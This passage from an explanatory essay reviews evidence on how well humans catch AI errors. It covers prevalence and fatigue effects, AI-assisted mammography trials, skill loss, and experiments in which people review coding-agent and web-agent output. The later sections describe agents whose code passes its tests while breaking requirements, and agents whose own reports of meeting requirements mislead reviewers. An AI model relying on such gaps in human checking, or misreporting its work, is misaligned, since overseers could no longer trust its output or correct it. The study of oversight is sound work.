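|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors missed | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Errors that slip through | 60 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Errors that review removes | 440 | 7 | 8.8 |

The more reliable assistant is much safer. Even without review, its work would contain only 10 errors, while the other assistant's work still contains 60 after review. But review removes only 70% of the more reliable assistant's errors, compared with 88% of the other's, so its advantage shrinks from 50 times fewer errors before review to 20 times fewer after.

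If people use a catch rate from a test with many errors to predict how many errors reviewers will miss from an assistant that makes few, they will expect 1.2 missed errors per 1,000 outputs when the actual number is 3.

Rarity would cancel out the benefit of a better assistant if halving the error rate doubled the share of errors that reviewers miss. This happens in Lijo's model until the worker stops checking. The experiments show a weaker effect. At Wolfe's three levels of prevalence, from highest to lowest, people missed 35, 16 and 3 targets per 1,000 images.

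Being stricter about rare errors also has an advantage. If reviewers raised false alarms at the Boston rates, they would wrongly object to 198 of the 990 sound outputs from the reliable assistant. Had they kept the laboratory threshold, they would have objected to 267. They therefore avoid 69 false alarms at the price of 1.8 more missed errors, which is a good bargain unless a missed error is more than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. A missing penicillin allergy may well be that bad, but a misspelt clinic name is not. (The difference in false alarms in Boston was not statistically significant, so the true ratio could be quite different.)

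An assistant's overall error rate may also be a poor guide to whether reviewers will catch a particular error, because people seem to adjust to the frequency of each kind of target. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a phone game about airport security looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players had probably had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a reviewer who corrects something in every third note could be alert to errors in general but unprepared for a kind that occurs once in a thousand notes.

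### Fatigue and time on task

People might also catch fewer errors the longer they work, but "longer" can mean several things. Fatigue is tiredness that builds up over a day's work or a night without sleep. Time on task is how long someone has worked, or how many cases they have read, since their last break. A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as time on a monitoring task increases. Readers can also report less because their threshold for reporting rises during a session, without any tiredness or loss of accuracy.

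The vigilance decrement was first noticed in radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had airmen watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. This research has influenced working rules, such as breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. The database Medline lists 608 studies on the subject, but Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work.

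### Reading after a day or night of work

Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 sets of bone images, once before a day's clinical work and once after it. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reader who raises false alarms on 10% of normal cases would catch about 66% of the fractures before work and 58% after it. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that readers viewed the images for longer at the end of the day and took longer to first look at the fracture, so they were not rushing.

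The drop in the area under the curve reflects a loss of accuracy rather than a change in caution, because the area does not depend on the threshold. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that readers saw the 30 easier cases before the 30 harder ones, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of time on task within a session.

*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews later experiments, which gave mixed results. A day's work reduced trainees' accuracy in finding lung nodules on CT scans from 79% to 75% but did not measurably affect qualified radiologists. Twenty radiologists who had just worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as 20 rested ones from earlier studies (0.945 and 0.944). Night shifts had a much larger effect in a study of twelve readers of bone images, who scored 0.926 during a normal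 day and 0.806 on the morning after working overnight. At a 10% false-alarm rate, those scores would mean catching about 78% of abnormal cases during a normal day and 48% after the night shift.

Records from real work also link long shifts to errors. Ten trainees who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch made major errors in 2% of the preliminary reports they wrote in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In another analysis, of 2.9 million examinations, major discrepancies were more common during longer shifts, towards the end of shifts and when radiologists had more to read. These are correlations, and harder cases may arrive late in a shift. None of Krupinski's three experiments tested whether the people who felt most tired made the most errors.

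### Reading many mammograms in a row

The English breast screening data seem to contradict this. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women by 360 qualified readers, and counted how many women each reader had assessed since a break of at least 20 minutes. They found no significant fall in cancer detection over as many as 200 women, which takes most readers more than two hours. False alarms became rarer, with readers recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

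In part of the data, two readers read the same women's images in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases late in the session can't explain the decline. Detection accuracy (d′) stayed about level while the reporting threshold rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to readers searching each image for less time and requiring more evidence before recalling anyone, the same two threshold changes that researchers use to explain the prevalence effect. A break partly reverses the change. Readers started at a recall rate of about 5% after at least eight hours away, and at 4.7% when the analysis also included breaks as short as 20 minutes.

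The data come from a randomised trial of whether changing the order of cases would help. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains that two readers assess every woman, and if both work through a batch in the same order, both will be least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader was therefore expected to lead to more detected cancers, but it made no difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). Batches contained only about 35 women, so the trial shows little about long sessions.

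Detection did fall slightly in Norway, where Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million screening readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. Over the first 100 cases in a batch, radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, a fall of 5%, and raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000, a fall of 19%. They avoided about 50 false alarms for each cancer they no longer detected.

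The two countries' best estimates of the fall in cancer detection are nearly the same, although only the Norwegian fall is statistically significant. The English model multiplies the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 for every five further women, with a confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 women, that is a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer a further explanation for any real difference, which is that English readers recall women on such slight evidence at the start of a session that becoming stricter mostly reduces recalls of women without cancer.

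### Why the results differ

Readers can stay accurate for two hours and still become less accurate by the tenth, which explains part of the conflict between these studies. The English and Norwegian studies followed readers within sessions, most of which probably lasted no more than a few hours. Krupinski's readers had already worked a full day, and the clearest drops in accuracy came after a night shift or more than ten hours of work.

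A separate analysis of the English data by time of day is evidence against tiredness as the reason readers recalled fewer women as a session went on. After 5 p.m., readers recalled about 7% more women than at other times, without a significant change in the number of cancers detected. If tiredness made readers recall fewer women, the recall rate should have fallen in the evening.

Mammogram readers also control their own pace. The image stays on the screen until they decide, and they choose when to take a break. A radar operator who looks away briefly, by contrast, may miss the signal. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, who also set their own pace, detection declined over time only when the flow of bags was heavy.

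Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate the effects of fatigue. Tired readers may relax in an experiment because nobody's health depends on their answers. But half of Krupinski's cases had fractures, so readers found them often enough to stay alert. In screening, they might read several hundred normal cases between cancers.

Checking an assistant's finished draft is like reading mammograms, because the text stays available until the reviewer gets to it. Unless an AI agent pauses for approval, watching it carry out one action after another is more like watching radar, so the old findings about vigilance are more likely to apply. Even with drafts, reviewers can set their own pace only if they don't have too many to check, which is less certain as the volume of AI-written code and text grows.

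## Screening trials and clinical use of AI in radiology

Readers in the experiments missed more cancers when the software had also missed them. But the researchers deliberately chose cases on which the software failed, and such cases are much rarer in ordinary screening. There, the benefit of the software correctly marking other women's cancers could easily outweigh the harm from those it misses.

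The first generation of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), spread in mammography in the early 2000s but produced many false marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis of community practice in which CAD failed to improve accuracy and made some measures worse. The best-known American studies were led by Joshua Fenton (2007) and Constance Lehman (2015). In Lehman's study, radiologists who read both with and without CAD found a smaller share of the cancers when they used it. That fits the laboratory results, but neither study was a randomised trial. Newer software also works differently, because it learns what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms instead of following features that engineers specified.

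### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on newer software comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial with 105,934 women at four Swedish sites. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening, as they did for half of the women in MASAI.

For the other half, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the case themselves. They were supposed to recall women whose scans had roughly the highest 1% of scores, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

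The results on detection and workload come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Those on interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

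| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The gain in sensitivity was even larger in extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see (71.1% with AI and 60% without; Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). On this evidence, women screened with AI were better off, or at least no worse off, despite any effect missing marks had on the readers.

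### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

A higher detection rate doesn't by itself show that screening missed less. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the radiologists might have missed others that mattered more. Interval cancers help show whether screening missed less, because they come to light even if neither the radiologists nor the software reported anything. They are the field's closest measure of omissions that doesn't depend on the checker.

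The main aim of the MASAI trial was to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a decrease. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer of the types with a poorer prognosis (43 versus 59).

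The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers radiologists miss. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, at least three radiologists reviewed each woman's earlier mammogram, which had been read as normal. They sorted the cancers into several groups, including reading errors, cancers with minimal signs, and cancers that were not visible. The count therefore includes some cancers that radiologists could not have seen. It can also omit a missed cancer that grows too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening round.

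The second problem affects the sensitivity figures in the table. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group, and the sensitivities count only these known cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers surfaced afterwards. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the remaining difference of 65 probably consists of cancers in the group without AI that nobody had found after two years, though chance may explain part of it. If that group also had 420 cancers, its two radiologists found 62% of them, not 73.8%. Some of the undiscovered cancers will appear at the next screening, and others would never have harmed anyone. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis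 (the detection of such harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer.

Hospitals could use a similar measure for AI summaries, such as the number of allergic reactions to drugs that doctors prescribed after reading a summary. This would reveal some omissions that the doctors did not catch, but not those that caused no harm.

### What a better total can hide

MASAI does not show how well radiologists caught the cancers that the software missed. In the experiment with letters, marks helped people overall but made them worse at finding unmarked targets, and the same could have happened in MASAI. The following figures are invented, except for 39%, which is the share of AI-missed cancers that Taib's ten readers found when they had AI. The totals are close to MASAI's sensitivities.

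| | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software flags | 85 | 63 (74%) | 75 (88%) |
| Cancers the software misses | 15 | 11 (74%) | 6 (39%) |
| All cancers | 100 | 74 | 81 |

A trial that reported only the bottom row would rightly be considered a success, even though the rate at which readers caught the software's misses had almost halved. MASAI's results are compatible with either such a drop or none. Any drop would be hard to attribute to automation bias, because scans with a score below 10 also had one reader instead of two.

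The loss in MASAI may have been smaller than in the experiments. Its radiologists searched each image before they saw any marks, so a missing mark could not shorten their first search. They were also willing to overrule the software, recalling only 38.9% of women with extra-high scores despite instructions to recall most of them.

However, the radiologists did see the risk score first, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans if they know cancer is rare there, and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring scans if they know it is common there. This deliberate use of the prevalence effect probably improves overall results, but it makes radiologists least suspicious of low-scoring scans, where the software may have missed a cancer.

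Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the harm, because they include so many cancer cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they flagged 59% of the mammograms, whereas the radiologists who originally screened the same women had flagged 34%.

With AI, sensitivity in the laboratory fell from 84% to 78%, but specificity rose from 67% to 85%. If all the radiologists are treated as a single reader, detection accuracy (d′) rose from 1.42 to 1.80 and the reporting threshold (c) rose from −0.28 to 0.13, so they became both more accurate and stricter. They may have started with an unusually low threshold, which the AI raised towards the level they would use in a clinic. Part of the drop among Taib's readers could have the same cause, since they too had raised many false alarms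 without AI.

### When the machine checks the radiologist

Several other studies used the software mainly to catch what the radiologists had missed. The largest is PRAIM, which included 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI.

The viewer's "safety net" shows an alert only when the radiologist has called a scan normal and the software has classified it as highly suspicious. The alert marks where to look, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. In Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women screened with AI. They accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

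Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This claim may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have spotted some of them. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with AI. PRAIM was not randomised, and some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans the AI had classified as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this, but Ciurescu and colleagues still give the most weight to the randomised evidence.

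In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's findings in view and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*).

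| Who flagged scans for discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI had missed. One radiologist alone caught 15 of those 23, or 65%. This is a rare measurement from real screening of how well people catch an AI's misses, but it is probably too high because it leaves out any cancers that all three readers missed. The radiologists also did not know what the AI had concluded. Taib's readers found far fewer AI-missed cancers when they could see the AI's output, so a radiologist in Stockholm who had seen the AI's verdicts might well have caught fewer than 15.

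Radiologists also seem to have been sceptical when only the AI flagged a scan. Of the 1,898 scans that only the AI flagged, 87 (5%) led to a recall, and 19 of those 87 women (22%) had cancer. Radiologists recalled 40% of the women whose scans a radiologist had flagged, and 15% of those recalled had cancer. These figures come from subtracting the study's totals from each other. The higher share of cancers among the AI-only recalls suggests that radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flag alone, and they may have dismissed some cancers. Dembrower and colleagues think that radiologists were less likely to recall a woman when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious.

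PRAIM's radiologists rejected 52% of the safety net's alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts they rejected had cancer. ScreenTrustCAD can't show whether AI reduces interval cancers, because AI read every woman's mammograms and there is no group without AI to compare with.

Two smaller studies also used AI as an additional reader. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, the AI reviewed scans after two radiologists had read them, which led to 24 more detected cancers (a 7% increase) and 70 more recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reported 115 cancers in 15,356 women. The AI alone flagged 10 of them, and it missed 13 that radiologists found. In one of those 13 cases, the AI gave the highest score to a suspicious area in the other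 breast.

In that study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Counting all cancers equally could therefore be misleading, since a machine could find more cancers than a person and still miss more of the dangerous ones. But the study included only 12 triple-negative cancers, of which the AI found 8 and the average radiologist found 10. In MASAI, by contrast, screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without.

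### When the radiologist checks the machine

A doctor checking an AI summary is in a different position from a radiologist with a safety net. To be in the same position, the doctor would read the record, write the summary, and then get an alert that it leaves out a penicillin allergy recorded at an earlier admission. The doctor could confirm this by opening one entry. The alert replaces a search of the whole record with a check of one entry, but only for omissions that the AI detects. The success of safety-net systems is therefore little evidence of whether a doctor would notice an allergy that the AI itself had left out.

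Among these studies, PRAIM's other feature, which tagged more than half of all scans as "normal", comes closest to that situation. Radiologists using the AI viewer could see the tag before they read the scan. The software also assessed the scans in the group without AI, which allows a rough comparison, although some radiologists may have seen its tags in their worklist before switching to other software.

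| Scans the software considered normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither radiologist used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 12.3 per 1,000 | 10.8 per 1,000 |
| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

Radiologists found cancers in these scans a little over half as often when at least one of them used the AI viewer. This is what we would expect from the laboratory experiments, but the evidence is weak. A gap this large would occur by chance roughly one time in 20, and these figures do not adjust for radiologists choosing when to use the viewer. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group, which complacency alone would not explain. Perhaps the AI group contained fewer cancers that the software had missed.

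Radiologists also read the tagged scans faster, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for scans without a tag or an alert. Some of that difference must come from the tagged scans being easier to read. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI, so it's unclear how much.

Radiologists found few cancers for the effort of checking the scans tagged "normal". They recalled 1,905 women with such scans in the AI group to find those 20 cancers, or one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher.

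The figures don't show whether the software missed few cancers or missed many that the radiologists also failed to catch, so they don't establish that human review of these scans is unnecessary. If the tagged scans included 30 cancers, the radiologists caught two-thirds of them, and their review was a decent check on very good software. But they caught only a tenth if there were 200, which would make the review a poor check on worse software. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years, and the number of interval cancers among those with tagged scans should help distinguish these possibilities.

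### What radiologists say they do

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with software that flags bleeding in the skull. Only four (6.2%) agreed that they tend to scrutinise a scan less thoroughly when the AI labels it negative. None of the four specialised in brain imaging, though about a third of the respondents did.

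These answers are weak evidence of how radiologists read. People may not want to admit to carelessness, or may not be aware of it. Alberdi's readers don't seem to have noticed when their software began to miss far more cancers, so they could hardly have reported how it affected them.

The low figure may still be accurate for this tool, because the radiologists rated it poorly. Only 18.5% agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 43.1% that it rarely missed important bleeding. Radiologists are probably less complacent with a tool they distrust. But such a tool also can't help them much, since 50.8% trusted the AI when it agreed with them and only 3.1% when it did not. A radiologist who trusts the AI only when it agrees will never correct a mistake because of it.

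About a third (32.3%) said they feel legally vulnerable if they override an AI recommendation. This could make them follow the software even when they don't believe it.

### Loss of unassisted skill

Relying on AI could also make people worse at finding things without it. That would weaken oversight, because people have to search for themselves to catch what the AI misses.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, using software that points out adenomas raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a different study, researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began to use it routinely. The share of patients with a detected adenoma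 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If doctors could choose when to use AI, they might have kept it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would help rule out the first two explanations. Sánchez counts the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right to me. Even if the loss is real, the study doesn't show how long it lasts or whether it reflects fading skill, lower motivation or a habit of waiting for the machine.

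A similar loss could have biased MASAI's results in the AI's favour. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups of women, rolling a die before each session to decide which one. If working with AI made them worse at reading without it, women in the group without AI got worse screening than they would have in an ordinary clinic.

The trial's reports allow a crude check on whether detection changed over time. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. Subtracting these women and their cancers from the final totals gives rates of about 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without it for the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection with AI rose because the radiologists were getting used to the software and perhaps trusting it more. The drop without AI is consistent with a loss of skill, but the later rate is based on only about 58 cancers,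 so the drop could easily be due to chance.

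## Experiments on people checking language model and agent output

People who check code, research answers or diagnoses from a language model first have to work out what could be wrong, unlike a radiologist, who knows roughly what a cancer looks like before opening an image.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the two together did worse, on average, than whichever did better alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as worse than either alone, which is a stronger claim. People can do worse than the better of the two and still do better with AI than without it. But the result suggests that people are often poor at judging which of an AI's answers to accept.

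### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files by itself. In each task the agent wrote one Python function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The code had to pass a set of hidden tests before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

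Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where a defect made the tests fail and a comment explained the problem, and one where the code passed the tests but broke a stated requirement. The researchers call this last kind of defect a silent defect. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

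Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39% (one result is missing).

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build class registers | Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
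| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The paper gives no catch rate for the visible failures but reports that participants readily identified them. These failures would have been hard to miss, because participants could not submit code that failed the tests.

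Participants were about as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed one. Their average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The paper reports confidence only for the tasks with silent defects, so it's unclear whether participants were more confident in correct code.

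Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, finding a defect may itself make people feel they checked thoroughly. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into repairing it. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably predicted who would catch a defect.

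### What the extra checks failed to test

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done some checking beyond the compulsory tests. But many of their checks could not have revealed the defect.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to "check" its code. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not reveal it. To find the mistake, a participant had to notice it while reading the code or think to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

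The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Radiologists in the eye-tracking studies, by contrast, had usually looked at the abnormality they missed. The faulty line of code was, however, on the participants' screens throughout. Some participants also asked the agent to write tests or handle unusual cases, which left the choice of what to test to the system they were reviewing.

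A passed test, like a source link in the penicillin summary, is no evidence about what it doesn't cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried a mix, and found the defect in the tags.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

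Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but more of the second-round checks addressed the specific requirements of the task. One participant who had failed a task that seemed to go well suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

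In the same experiment, seeing a visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before any visible failure and 12 of 24 (50%) that came immediately after one. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. However, the last figure comes from only six people, and the experiment tested vigilance on later tasks, not on the rest of the same task.

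### Following an agent's steps

An agent that browses the web can make a mistake at any of dozens of steps, so developers often show users a trace, a list of what the agent did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people find errors using traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and saves screenshots as it works.

In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once while watching or correcting the agent. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or the time limit, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

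In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Another participant noticed that a list had only five of the six tuna recipes, but decided that five was "probably good enough".

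In the second study, twelve people, eight of them from the first, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. For each task, they saw one of three kinds of summary, which the researchers had made by hand, and could consult the full trace beside it.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
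| Text with claims linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. Participants misjudged almost half of the wrong answers when they used the text with linked claims, which is the closest of the three to a summary with source links. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, so some of the differences between them may be due to task difficulty.

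The third study combined the best features in a new interface, which showed the full trace, linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
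| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't give the counts in the first two rows, but they follow from its percentages and average ratings. Participants caught 54% of wrong answers with either interface, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from their no longer rejecting right answers. With the new interface, they spotted wrong answers about 40 seconds faster but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Both differences are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence only just excludes it.

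The new interface made the agent's account easier to follow but added no independent evidence. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own report, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant, who felt unable to check whether the agent's search was complete, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

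The list of assumptions was meant to solve this problem by drawing attention to alternatives, as in Fok and Weld's maze with three exits. Participants liked the list, and some in the second study used it to find errors. But it can include only assumptions that somebody has identified, and two people in the third study worried that a short list meant details were missing.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would appear among people who check only what is on the screen.

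### Physicians who receive wrong advice

In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received its ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The physicians in this second group reasoned significantly less accurately, although their training should have prepared them well for a language model's mistakes.

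According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the average difference between the groups probably understates the harm to those who read the wrong advice. But the comparison group received good advice, and its benefit may account for part of the difference. The trial also had no physicians without the training, as Sánchez points out, so although it shows that the course didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, it can't show whether the course helped.

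*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment, a simulation in which 223 health professionals did worse with incorrect AI recommendations than with none.

Showing physicians the model's reasoning may not protect them from biased answers either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, or worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to nearly 5,900.

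Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This matches the pattern in Vaccaro's meta-analysis, where humans and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

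Sánchez suggests that the result differs from mammography, where AI does help readers, because checking takes more effort. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one place in the image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In Osano's terms, only the first check is bounded. The trial didn't test this explanation, and the physicians may instead have asked the model poor questions or held on to their first impressions.

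### Reviewing drafted notes and messages

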